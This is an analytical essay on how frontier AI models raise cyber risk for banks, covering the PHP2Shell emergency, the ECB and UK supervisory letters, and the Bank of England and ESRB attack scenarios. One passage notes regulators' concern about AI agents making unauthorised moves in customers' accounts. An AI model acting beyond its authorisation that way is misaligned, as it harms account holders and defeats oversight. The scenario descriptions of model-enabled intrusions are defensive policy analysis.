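If 20 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month, and the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail in the same month is about 1.4 in a million. That would happen roughly once every 61,000 years.

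Now suppose that all 20 banks depend on one component, which has a 1% chance of failing each month and stops every bank when it does. Five or more banks then fail together about once every 100 months, or roughly every eight years. The average is 0.2 bank failures a month in both cases. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would find the same 1% monthly risk in both systems and could not tell them apart.

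In practice, a shared flaw rarely stops every bank, because banks run different versions and settings. But even if only one component failure in 50 stopped five or more banks, outages of that size would still happen about once in 5,000 months, nearly 150 times as often as if banks failed independently.

Separate attacks can produce a similar result if they become common enough, which is how the ESRB's systematic risk could become systemic. If each bank's independent risk of failure rose from 1% to 10% a month, five or more would fail in the same month about once every 23 months, even if they shared no component.

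Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), develop a more general version of the argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They prove that when many AI agents are built on the same underlying model, the shared model leaves a minimum level of risk that remains however many agents are added. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are only illustrative, but the reasoning about shared dependence also applies to ordinary software.

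An attack can be worse than an accident of the same kind because the attacker chooses the time and the target, whereas a bad update comes at a random time. An attacker will prefer a component that many firms use if attacking it is no harder than attacking a rare one. In the example of the 20 banks, an attacker would not wait for the 1% chance to come up, and might strike on the day when most salaries are paid.

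Japan had an accident of this kind on 6 November 2026, when a fault at a computer centre shared by 128 credit unions disrupted 3,430 branches. Customers could not withdraw cash from ATMs, make transfers or use online banking, according to Son Dakika's *Japonya'da 3 bin 430 şubede bankacılık işlemleri durdu* (2026). Officials said it was a technical fault and not a cyberattack. Brooks (2026), in *Japan’s 128-Credit-Union Outage Exposes Shared Banking Risks*, attributes it to an equipment failure related to a system update.

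The 128 credit unions would almost certainly not have failed at the same time if they had used separate systems. But EconoTimes' *Japan Banking Outage Disrupts Cash Access at 128 Credit Unions* (2026) reports that various institutions had restored service by seven that evening. Many firms can therefore fail at once without causing a financial crisis if they recover quickly. The ESRB's argument depends on failures lasting long enough, or affecting important enough functions, to get other firms into trouble.

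Disruption could spread through payments. Banks use the money they receive during the day to make their own payments. If a large bank can receive money but not send it, cash builds up there and other banks run short. A central bank can lend the other banks what they need for a while, but it cannot send the missing payments on the large bank's behalf without knowing what they are.

The claim about lost confidence is harder to test. The European Systemic Risk Board says that most past cyber incidents in finance did not spread beyond the firm they hit. Its three scenarios are hypothetical, and it attaches no probabilities to them. Customers may forgive an evening without ATMs, especially if their money is still there, but they may be less patient if outages happen every month or if the bank cannot say whether their balances are correct.

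### Whether attackers gain first

The ESRB expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short to medium term. Defenders should gain more later, as they have from earlier technologies. They are slower to benefit because a bank has to keep its services running, follow rules about changes to its systems and wait for suppliers to write patches, while an attacker can use a new model immediately. Some of a bank's oldest programs may be very hard to secure.

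A second invented example shows how a bank can patch faster and still become more exposed. If attackers need 14 days to write an exploit after a flaw becomes public, and the bank needs 30 days to install the patch, the bank is exposed for 16 days per flaw. With 40 flaws a month, the total is 640 days of exposure.

AI then cuts the attackers' time to one day, while the bank halves its own time to 15. Exposure per flaw falls slightly, to 14 days, but if the number of flaws rises to 100 a month, total exposure rises to 1,400 days. If developers later run out of old flaws to find and the number returns to 40 a month, the total falls to 560 days, less than at the start.

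The prediction that defenders will eventually win therefore depends partly on old flaws running out. That is a reasonable assumption for a program nobody changes, but most programs change, and new code brings new flaws. So defenders would also have to use the models to check code before releasing it.

Attackers may not gain first, because a restricted release gives defenders a head start. If the restriction works for a while, the advantage may go to defenders, then to attackers, and then back to defenders. But the ESRB expects that attackers will probably get comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, open access or their own development. A head start also helps little until users install the patches, and some countries and many firms never had one.

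Another objection is that finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The attacker also needs an exploit that works on real systems and, for a theft, a way to move the money before someone stops the transfer. A bank can defend itself at each stage, and it can study its own source code.

Nagaraj and Lee are less optimistic about the long run, at least for the worst events. In their model, a better detection system loses value as attackers improve, whereas removing a dangerous possibility, for instance by making a certain kind of transfer impossible, protects against every future attacker. If firms rely mainly on detection, the attackers' advantage in the most extreme cases grows as both sides get better AI. Ordinary attacks could then become less successful even as rare, very large ones become more likely.

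That would be compatible with the ESRB's view of the average attack. The disagreement matters because supervisors of the whole system care most about the rare large attack. In the near term, the ESRB's view seems more likely to be right for firms that patch slowly, since the AI-driven attacks British officials reported in November relied on known weaknesses. It is much less certain for large banks that can use the restricted models themselves.

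### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP tested several of these claims. PHP is a programming language that helps run an estimated 70% of the world's websites, according to CNA's *What is PHP and why did it take government websites offline?* (2026). Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. Together, the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server and, at worst, take it over.

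The developers had planned to release the patches later but brought the release forward to 21 October after technical details leaked. IT Finanzmagazin's *Neun Tage Blindflug* (2026) reports that Amazon had already seen a first attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days earlier. By that measure, users had no time to install the patches before the first attempted attack.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and a total in the millions by the next day. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials said they had not seen one succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

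Japanese banks suspended services before any attacker had done them visible harm. Of the country's 95 regional banks, 85 suspended some services (髙岡, *【PHP騒動】地銀95行中85行が｢一部サービス停止｣*, 2026). MUFG Bank, the country's largest, stopped taking online applications for investment trust accounts, and Shizuoka Bank announced a temporary shutdown of its website and app (IT Finanzmagazin, *PHP2Shell-Sicherheitslücken bedrohen weiterhin auch Banken und Finanzdienstleister*, 2026). Four months earlier, in June, the chair of Japan's banking lobby had warned that AI might force lenders to suspend ATMs and online banking (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 2026).

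Nepal's central bank suspended its website and other services (Peoples' Review's *Nepal Rastra Bank temporarily shuts down website, services over PHP security risk* (2026)), and Bangladesh's also closed its website (*Bangladesh Bank shuts website as global cyber threats raise alarm* (2026)). Croatia's central bank, asked whether the country's banks were in danger, said that it was monitoring the situation (tportal's *Europske institucije gase stranice zbog opasnih propusta* (2026)).

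A single shared flaw disrupted most of a country's regional banks at once, but the disruption was not systemic. *PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务* (钱, 2026) reports that Japan's bankers' association found no effect on settlement between banks. Germany's savings banks also saw no effect on online banking. Banks usually keep their core accounts and payment systems separate from their public websites. A flaw in the software that runs settlement would have been much harder to handle, because a central bank cannot close its settlement system for a day as easily as its website.

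Mass exploitation had still not appeared by the end of the month, mainly, it seems, because the flaws were hard to use. Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, examined a published demonstration and found that an attack depended on the exact version and set-up of the server. On busy sites, which spread visitors over many machines, an attacker would have needed a huge number of attempts and would probably have been noticed. Luitjes, a freelance developer who does not write exploits professionally, thought quiet sites with standard settings were more at risk.

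The security analyst Adrian Sanabria reached a similar view in the second week. Attackers had got into decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract them, but Sanabria had seen no break-ins at real organisations. None of the public exploits seemed to work, though at least two security firms apparently had working ones they had not released. Sanabria thought defenders had been lucky "so far".

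The patches and shutdowns may also have helped by removing targets, though nobody can say how many attacks they prevented. But attackers still had targets, because many servers were running outdated versions of PHP (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). If the flaws had been easy to exploit, attackers should have done widespread damage to those servers. The difficulty of the attack therefore explains the limited damage better than the speed of the defence does.

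*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that people in the security industry were still arguing in December about whether they had overreacted. With hindsight, many of the shutdowns were probably unnecessary. But on 21 October a bank knew only that the flaws were critical, that details had leaked and that closing a few web pages for a day would do little harm. Closing them was reasonable even if the attack never came. It would be less reasonable for a bank to go offline for every such alarm, because its customers would then get the unreliable service that the ESRB fears attackers will cause.

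The emergency also showed how hard it is to rank flaws quickly. In the first days, a widely used forecast put the chance that attackers would exploit the flaws at only about 5 to 12%, although they were already trying. The forecast jumped to 99.98% around 26 October. A bank that ranked patches by that forecast would have moved this one to the top several days late. Most banks had already put it there because of the flaws' severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

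Many banks first had to find out which of their systems used PHP, because internal lists were often incomplete, IT Finanzmagazin reports. On 29 October the security-rating firm Cysmo scanned the 50 largest banks and 50 largest insurers in the German market from outside. It found more than 12,000 servers reachable from the internet, with between 10 and more than 2,500 at each institution. Employees of Cysmo and a consulting firm wrote the article, so they have an interest in stressing the problem, but the need for a complete list is hard to dispute. One security researcher told CNBC that his team had built a working PHP2Shell exploit in less than a day, so a bank that takes a day to find its PHP servers could have no time left to test the patch.

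## What supervisors ask of banks when the threat is not fully known

A supervisor that cannot test a restricted AI model can still tell banks how to prepare for it, as long as it chooses measures that are worth taking across a wide range of possible attacker abilities. For example, a bank will need a backup that intruders cannot reach, whether they used a frontier AI model, bought a stolen password or worked for the bank.

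Other defences target a known tool. A filter that blocks one hacking tool's traffic can be cheap and very effective, but it stops working when attackers switch tools. A patch protects more broadly because it stops everyone who would have exploited a flaw, but it fixes only that flaw.

Some invented numbers show why this matters to someone who knows little about the attacker. Suppose that dividing a bank's network into sealed sections costs €1 million a year and cuts the loss from a break-in from €40 million to €10 million. If p is the chance of a break-in each year, the work pays for itself when

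30p > 1, so p > 3.3%.

A bank that is confident the chance is at least 5% should go ahead, even if it does not know whether the true figure is 5% or 50%.

Suppose a filter against one AI model costs the same and saves the same €30 million, but only when the attacker uses that model. If the chance of a break-in is 10% a year and the model could be used in 2% to 60% of break-ins, the filter has a 0.2% to 6% chance of being useful in a given year. The break-even point of 3.3% lies inside that range, so the bank cannot tell whether the filter is worth buying without a better estimate of how often attackers use the model.

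Sealed sections still depend on some assumptions about the attacker. If the most capable models could get through the barriers, and the bank saved only €10 million, it would break even at 10%. Supervisors therefore ask for several layers of defence, so that a bank whose barriers fail still has backups.

### The European Central Bank's letter of 7 July

The European Central Bank (ECB) has made some of the most detailed demands. On 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning, Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of all the banks the ECB supervises directly. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) gave them until 31 October to send in an action plan.

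Buch did not mention Mythos or Anthropic. The letter describes a long-term shift rather than "a risk tied to any single tool". Buch thinks the new models greatly increase the speed and scale of existing risks rather than create entirely new ones.

*ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reports that the letter also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. JPMorganChase, which had early access to Mythos Preview, therefore received the same request as banks without access to the model.

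Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the Supervisory Board, had announced the letter a month earlier. In *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026) credited tools like Mythos with much the same advantages as the ESRB later did, such as speed and the ability to combine minor flaws. He called this the ECB's "current understanding", a fair description given that the ECB did not have the model. He asked banks to spend enough, patch promptly, watch their suppliers and tell each other about threats, measures that did not depend on that understanding being exactly right.

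Each plan had to set out concrete measures, the resources and deadlines for them, and who was responsible. An annex lists six areas for the plan to cover.

| Area | Examples of what the ECB suggests |
|---|---|
| Exposed systems | List all technology, including open-source components, and keep as little as possible reachable from the internet |
| Patching | Prepare for larger and more frequent batches, with enough staff and with emergency procedures written into suppliers' contracts |
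| Monitoring | Watch access logs and network traffic for signs of intrusion |
| Governance and suppliers | Check whether budgets and staff are sufficient, and how ready suppliers are for faster patching |
| Layered defences | Assume that intruders will get in, divide up networks and replace outdated technology |
| Recovery | Test backups regularly, rehearse fast and large attacks, and exchange information with other banks |

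The ECB wants quick progress in the first four areas. It treats layered defences and recovery as structural work, which takes longer because a bank may have to replace programs that have run for decades.

Recovery depends least on who the attacker is. Elderson gave the example of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. In 2023 attackers hit its New York branch with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The bank had plenty of capital, but the attack still disrupted settlement in the market for US government debt. To meet the bank's obligations, staff reportedly had to send a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick. Rehearsing such a workaround would also help a bank recover from an attack by a much stronger AI model.

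Buch also encouraged banks to use AI for defence, for example to scan for vulnerabilities, but only after assessing the tool's risks and with people overseeing it. The letter does not tell banks to obtain any particular model. Such a demand would have been awkward because Anthropic decided who could have the best one.

In a suggestion that goes beyond technology, Buch wrote that banks could consider whether their lending policies still reflected the risks, presumably because a borrower whose business an attack has shut down may be unable to repay.

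### The legal basis in DORA

The letter relies on an existing law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and creates no new one. DORA has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025 and makes a bank's management body responsible for technology risk. Banks must also keep an inventory of their systems, detect and report serious incidents, maintain backups, test their defences and manage the risks from their suppliers. Some banks must undergo tests in which specialists imitate a real attacker.

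These duties apply whatever tools an attacker uses. According to Elderson, DORA requires banks to keep improving how they manage technology and cyber risk. A bank that did enough in 2025 could therefore fall short in 2026 if the threat grows and the bank changes nothing. This requirement lets the ECB ask banks for more without waiting for new legislation.

The law is much less specific about how a bank should respond. The ECB offers the actions in the annex "for consideration", so a bank could decline to divide its network in the way the annex describes if it protected itself well by other means. Elderson likewise said that a bank can comply fully with the law without adopting any of the good practices the ECB collects and shares, if it does something else that suits its circumstances better.

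The action plan itself is harder to refuse. Buch wrote only that the bank "should" submit it, but the law firm A&O Shearman treats it as a requirement. Its *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) calls the letter "a material escalation of supervisory expectations". A bank that ignored the request would have to explain itself to the supervisors who assess it every year and can order it to make changes.

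The ECB also eased some of its other demands on banks. It moved the deadline for its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and said it might adjust inspections case by case. It was also willing to consider delays in fixing earlier problems if they had little to do with the new priorities and took up a lot of the technology staff's time. The people who answer supervisors' questions are often the ones who should be repairing systems. But the ECB will now wait five more months for its regular data, during a period when it particularly needs them.

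### The comparison of banks' plans

Each large bank has its own team of supervisors, which discusses the plan with the bank and monitors progress. The ECB also intends to compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

Comparing banks' plans could reveal problems that no single plan would show. If 30 banks each plan to call the same security company after an attack, the company may not have enough people to help them all in the same week. A bank might also consider 20 days a good time to install an urgent patch until it learns that similar banks need five.

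But the plans describe what banks intend to do, so a bank with good writers and poor engineers could do well in the comparison. Supervisors will need evidence of completed work, such as the share of urgent patches a bank installed on time, before they can tell which plans were useful.

Banks had 116 days to prepare. In that time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so a plan built around the abilities of Mythos Preview would have been out of date before the ECB received it. The PHP emergency began ten days before the deadline, and a plan to list every system and patch the exposed ones first would have been useful while it lasted.

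The ECB has published little about the plans since the deadline. In a speech on 7 December, Buch said the ECB was reviewing them and would share its findings and good practices with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats from frontier AI*.

Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported on 20 November that the ECB's latest annual review of the banks it supervises had found deficiencies at 92% of them, and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. Elderson had earlier given the more encouraging figure that banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings from a 2024 ECB cyber exercise. Both figures can be true, since inspectors can find new problems while banks fix old ones. The 92% figure also does not measure how serious the deficiencies are.

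### The British approach

The British authorities acted earlier than the ECB but asked for less in writing. On 15 May the Bank of England issued a joint statement with the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury make a stronger claim about the models in their statement than the ECB does in its letter. They say the models' cyber abilities already exceed those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost. In his letter to Parliament eight weeks later, Bailey was more careful about what the tests had shown.

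The authorities wanted firms to act in five areas: governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection, and response and recovery. Boards should understand the risks well enough to set a direction. Firms should be able to repair more flaws, faster, using automation where appropriate, and should consider whether they have suitable insurance. Most of this would fit in the ECB's annex.

The statement lists what firms should be doing, but ends with a note that it is "not intended to introduce new expectations". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reads the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. After an incident, a firm would find it difficult to argue that it had not been warned.

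More specific advice came from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), through which the authorities and the industry work together to keep services running. Its guidance suggests that firms may need to repair flaws in days rather than weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The guidance has no legal force of its own, but a bank's technology chief can cite it when asking the board for more staff.

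On 2 September the FCA published what firms had told it about using frontier models, again without new rules or expectations. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that firms were getting better at finding and analysing flaws with the models' help, but that the results also depended on "harness engineering", the FCA's term for the environment, controls and processes around a model. A bank may therefore gain little at first from access to a powerful model.

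The most recent British advice is draft guidance on cyber risk, which the Bank of England, its supervisory arm the Prudential Regulation Authority, and the FCA published on 19 November. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, reports that it advises banks and insurers to make cyber risk a board-level responsibility. The regulators again said that they were clarifying existing rules, not adding to them. They also published a set of non-binding practices on AI and cyber risk, which is not part of the consultation on the draft, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

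The reasons to involve the board are practical. A security team can rank patches, but it cannot decide to close the website for a day, delay a new product to free up programmers or spend several years replacing the main ledger. Those decisions cost money and upset customers, so someone with authority over the whole bank has to make them.

The FCA also said that firms had reported more cyber incidents in October than in any other month of the previous 18 months. The PHP emergency happened that month and may explain some of the increase.

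### Singapore, Australia and Canada

The ECB's annex refers banks to advice from government cyber agencies in Singapore, Canada and Australia. These agencies advise organisations of all kinds, while other authorities supervise banks.

Some of those authorities already had binding rules that become stricter as threats grow. Since 2019 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority has held bank boards ultimately responsible for information security and required banks to keep their security capability up to date as vulnerabilities and threats change. Since 2020 Singapore's central bank has required banks to install security patches within a time that matches the risk of each vulnerability, and to reduce the risk another way if no patch exists.

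Neither rule needed amending when Mythos Preview appeared. If attackers can turn a flaw into an exploit in hours, a month is no longer a suitable time for fixing a serious one. The weakness of such rules is that the bank and its supervisor must agree on how great the risk is when both may know very little about it.

### The United States

American federal bank regulators put less in writing than their European counterparts. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, reported on 29 May that the American regulators had set no formal expectations about AI's effect on cyber risk.

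The Treasury secretary had, however, called in the heads of the largest banks in April. A meeting like this can get results faster than a letter, but it informs only those who attend, and smaller banks have no record of it to consult.

On 21 May, New York State's Department of Financial Services wrote to the firms it regulates, warning that AI models able to find and exploit flaws very quickly might soon be widely available and urging them to improve their security before then. Faegre Drinker's *New York Department of Financial Services Warns of Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) reports that the department also issued guidance on measures firms could consider. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public 19 days after the warning, with safeguards on cyber work.

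In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) wrote in June that federal regulators had signalled that AI was moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but argued that banks still had to face the risks. The regulators were referring to banks' exposure to generative AI in general, where their reason is reasonable, since a rule about how to check a chatbot could be obsolete within a year. It is a much weaker reason for silence about cyber defence, because advice to keep tested backups and know which systems face the internet does not go out of date when a new model appears.

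Later in the year, federal policy moved towards narrower supervision. On 27 August, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalised new standards that direct their examiners to focus on material financial risks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026).

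The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. But examiners who spend less time on trivial paperwork have more time for serious security problems, and a major cyberattack is certainly a material financial risk. Much depends on whether examiners can press a bank about a flaw before it causes a loss. If they can't, the policies will work badly against a threat that nobody has measured.

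In September, Harker (2026) noted in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that recent federal guidance had stopped short of setting rules for banks' own use of AI, but argued that examiners already had some of the tools they needed. The ECB takes a similar position on DORA, except that it has told banks in detail how it intends to use its tools.

Two more federal projects are still open. In one, four agencies have proposed new guidance on the risks from banks' suppliers and other outside partners, and are taking comments until 16 December. The new guidance will replace the existing guidance but will not be binding, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

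The FDIC has also asked how its examinations of banks' technology could focus better on technology-related risks. Bracken (2026), in *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, reported this on 30 November and linked it to concern about AI agents making unauthorised moves in customers' accounts. Misbehaving agents are a different problem from an attacker with a frontier model, though better examinations could help with both. US federal regulators have therefore gone from saying nothing to consulting, but they have not asked for anything like the ECB's action plans.

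| Authority and date in 2026 | What it requires | What it only advises |
|---|---|---|
| UK authorities, 15 May | Nothing beyond existing rules | Steps in five areas, from governance to recovery |
| New York State, 21 May | Nothing beyond existing rules | Better security before the models spread |
| CMORG, June | Nothing | Repairs in days where firms used to take weeks |
| ECB, 7 July | An action plan by 31 October, as well as DORA's existing duties | The particular measures in the plan |
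| UK regulators, 19 November | Nothing beyond existing rules | Board responsibility for cyber risk (draft), and practices on AI |
| US federal agencies, autumn | Nothing new on AI-enabled attacks | Better management of suppliers (draft) |

### Whether the advice is only cyber hygiene

Much of what supervisors are asking for is old advice. The ECB's annex includes routine precautions, known as cyber hygiene, such as knowing which systems you have, patching them and asking users for a second proof of identity. The British authorities said that they were reinforcing existing messages. A sceptical banker might conclude that supervisors had learned nothing from Mythos and were using it as a reason to repeat earlier advice.

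Supervisors accept much of this. Elderson answered that frontier models are exposing weaknesses "that were too often tolerated for too long". When few people could find an obscure flaw, a bank could probably leave it unfixed for a year without being attacked. If a cheap tool can find the same flaw in an afternoon, the old precaution of fixing it becomes urgent.

The evidence mostly supports Elderson. The 92% in the ECB's review suggests few banks have finished the basics. The AI-driven attacks that British officials described in November relied on known kinds of weakness, and ordinary precautions work well against those. A bank would be making a mistake if it ignored these precautions to prepare for something more exotic.

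Cyber hygiene is a less convincing answer to the most capable attackers. Elderson himself warned that the new models may be effective against defences once considered state of the art. A bank could install every patch on the day it came out and still be breached by an attacker who exploits a flaw nobody else knows about. The less routine parts of the ECB's letter matter more here, especially the advice to assume that intruders will get in and to rehearse attacks that are faster and larger than any so far. How severe those rehearsals should be is a separate question.

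The sceptical banker could more convincingly question enforcement, since another letter may not change much if supervisors have wanted these things for years and most banks still have weaknesses. The ECB's plans should help a little because they include dates and name the people responsible, which makes missed promises easy to spot.

But the letter does not set a maximum number of days for installing a critical patch. This is understandable, because the right number depends on the system, and any number chosen in July might have been too generous by October. Without a limit, though, a supervisor will often find it hard to say that a bank has patched too slowly. Supervisors can compare the plans to see which banks are slower than others, but they still won't know whether the fastest bank is fast enough.

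### Patching quickly under rules that require testing

A bank could also object that supervisors want it to patch faster while their own rules slow it down. DORA requires a bank to record, test, assess and approve changes to its systems in a controlled way. An engineer who needs to install an urgent patch on a Friday night may have to wait for approval from people who are off work.

Supervisors mainly reply that the rules already allow for urgency. DORA's detailed standards let a bank make emergency changes first and assess and approve them afterwards. The ECB's annex recommends arrangements for quick, risk-based repairs "while maintaining operational stability", giving priority to critical fixes and internet-facing systems. The British statement similarly asks firms to repair flaws faster while limiting the operational risks of doing so.

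This shows that fast patching can be legal, but neither authority says how many extra outages it would accept in exchange for fewer unpatched flaws, so the bank has to decide. A manager will have to answer to the supervisor for causing an outage by hurrying or letting in an attacker by waiting. Because the manager is certain to be blamed for the outage, while the attack may never come, a cautious manager will tend to wait.

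The ECB's most useful reply is to ask banks, in a less prominent part of the annex, to review their risk limits, including measures and thresholds that account for more frequent patching. A board could, for instance, decide in advance to accept two short outages of the mobile app a year in order to fix critical flaws within 48 hours. It would probably set a stricter limit on outages for the payment system. Engineers would then know whether to risk an outage to install an urgent patch, and supervisors could challenge the board's limits before anything went wrong.

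Elderson acknowledged that large banks have the budgets for this work and that small and medium-sized ones may struggle, but he did not accept this as a reason to do less. Many small banks also rely on outside suppliers to install their patches. The ECB holds banks fully accountable for the risks of the services they buy, and suggests that they write faster repairs into their contracts. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small one may have to take the contract the supplier offers unless the authorities can deal with the supplier directly.

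## Scenarios, stress tests and choices under uncertainty

Supervisors have to decide how much preparation to ask of banks before they know how strong attackers' AI models will be. Banks usually prepare for the future by estimating probabilities. A mortgage lender with decades of records can predict fairly well how many borrowers will stop paying next year, and can set money aside to cover the losses. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight called this kind of problem risk and distinguished it from uncertainty, where nobody has good grounds for choosing a probability.

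Cyberattacks were hard to predict even before Mythos Preview. In a speech published by the Bank of England, Liz Oakes noted that the National Cyber Security Centre reported over 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. If incidents happened independently at a steady rate of 89 a year, there would rarely be more than about 110 in a year. Either the rate rose or the incidents came in clusters, and a forecast based on 2024 would have been badly wrong either way.

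Frontier models make the old records even less useful. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, argues that these models reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack. People who could not have attacked a bank in 2024, and so do not appear in the records, may be able to in 2027.

Supervisors therefore use scenarios. A scenario describes one way events could unfold, in enough detail for a bank to work out what it would do. Someone has to decide that the scenario is worth planning for, but they do not need to know how likely it is.

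British rules require a bank to set an impact tolerance for each important service, such as card payments. This is the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. The bank must be able to stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Severe means bad enough to defeat ordinary precautions, and plausible means that an informed person could explain how it might happen, even if it never has. The phrase doesn't set a probability, so a bank and its supervisor can disagree about what is plausible.

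Frontier AI has probably widened the range of plausible attacks. A break-in that spreads through one bank over a week has long been a realistic threat. Break-ins at several banks in one afternoon might once have seemed far-fetched, but Bailey told Parliament in July that banks' controls and recovery plans must now work in faster and more severe scenarios.

### The Bank of England's three scenarios

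The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) lists the most important unknowns: how fast the models improve, how far their abilities spread to attackers, and how quickly and well firms adapt. In July, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) combined these into three "indicative scenarios".

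In the best case, the models' ability to attack does not grow rapidly, it spreads slowly to criminals and hostile states, and defenders adapt in time. Banks and their suppliers fix flaws about as fast as people find them, so the backlog stays roughly stable. Banks would still have to patch continuously, and some patches would cause outages. They would move money and staff from new products to security, and might come to rely on a handful of AI companies to find and fix their flaws. Attacks on other industries could leave some borrowers temporarily short of cash, but the Bank expects little effect on banks' balance sheets.

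In the middle scenario, the models improve but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on their own. Large banks and suppliers strengthen their defences, while smaller ones lag behind. The main danger is then the failure of a service that many firms share, such as a small supplier's software or a telephone network. Shutting down a shared service as a precaution could disrupt its customers as much as an attack would.

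In the worst case, the models improve rapidly, attackers get them quickly through leaks or open-weight releases, and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog of known but unfixed flaws grows sharply. Attackers could use the same flaw at several firms at once, and banks might have to install patches they had not tested. Suppliers might not be able to help all their customers at the same time. Disruption could then spread through payments, trading, clearing and settlement, and confidence would suffer most if nobody could tell how bad the damage was.

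The Bank does not attach probabilities to the three scenarios, but it firmly predicts that banks will have to patch much faster and more often in all of them. There was already good evidence for this in July. Mozilla had fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in a month, about 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks had covered 26 published vulnerabilities in its May update, up from fewer than five in a normal month. A bank can therefore hire more people to test patches without first deciding which scenario it believes.

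The best case has become less likely since then. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reports that in September the committee said interconnected weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to cause trouble, and named AI among the threats. The committee did not put a number on the increase. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that AI agents and open-weight models in particular had become more sophisticated, and that cyber and operational risks were now a more prominent threat to financial stability.

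In July the Bank cited evidence that open-weight models might be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and December.

But the autumn's disruptions mostly resembled the middle scenario. In Japan, both the PHP shutdowns and the credit-union outage came from technology that many firms shared. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), also from November, similarly attributes increased operational risk to both rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers.

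### The European Systemic Risk Board's three scenarios

The European Systemic Risk Board wrote its scenarios as short stories, with culprits and motives.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use frontier models to steal from small banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies. Several cryptocurrency firms suffer catastrophic losses, and some go bankrupt. Most banks lose little, though the authorities have to take over one that is failing. Customers of other small banks still move their money to larger ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs. The financial system keeps working, but even small banks that nobody attacked lose business.

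In the second story, a few powerful states use the models to spy on large EU banks and on the authorities. Within three months, intelligence services have hidden access to most of them. The large banks notice oddities in their systems but generally dismiss them as noise. The ECB and several national central banks see more sophisticated attacks but remain convinced that nobody has got in. Over the following years, competitors outside the EU use the stolen information to win business from European banks.

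In the most severe scenario, a state with second-tier cyber abilities obtains a working frontier model. Intelligence agencies expect it to attack military and energy targets, but it breaks into payment and settlement systems instead. When the state can no longer hide its use of the model, it attacks early and spreads false information to frighten the public. It also leaks the model, so criminals and activists join in. The operators' emergency arrangements cannot cope, and the damage is systemic.

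The six scenarios differ in who has a frontier model:

| Scenario | Attackers' access | Defenders' access |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, best case | Spreads slowly | Major firms and suppliers use the models well |
| Bank of England, middle | Not specified | Large firms and suppliers use the models, but resilience is uneven |
| Bank of England, worst case | Quick, through leaks or open-weight models | Not specified, but firms adapt too slowly |
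| ESRB, loss of trust in small institutions | Criminals obtain models, while illicit sellers offer weaker ones that may be fakes | No authorised access in the EU |
| ESRB, espionage | A few powerful states | EU financial authorities fail to get access |
| ESRB, disruption of core infrastructure | One state, then criminals and activists | EU institutions have nothing comparable |

In all three of the ESRB's scenarios, European defenders lack access to the best models, because the scenarios were written when the US export-control order had cut EU institutions off. The Bank of England is more hopeful about defenders' access but gives more weight to outages caused by patching.

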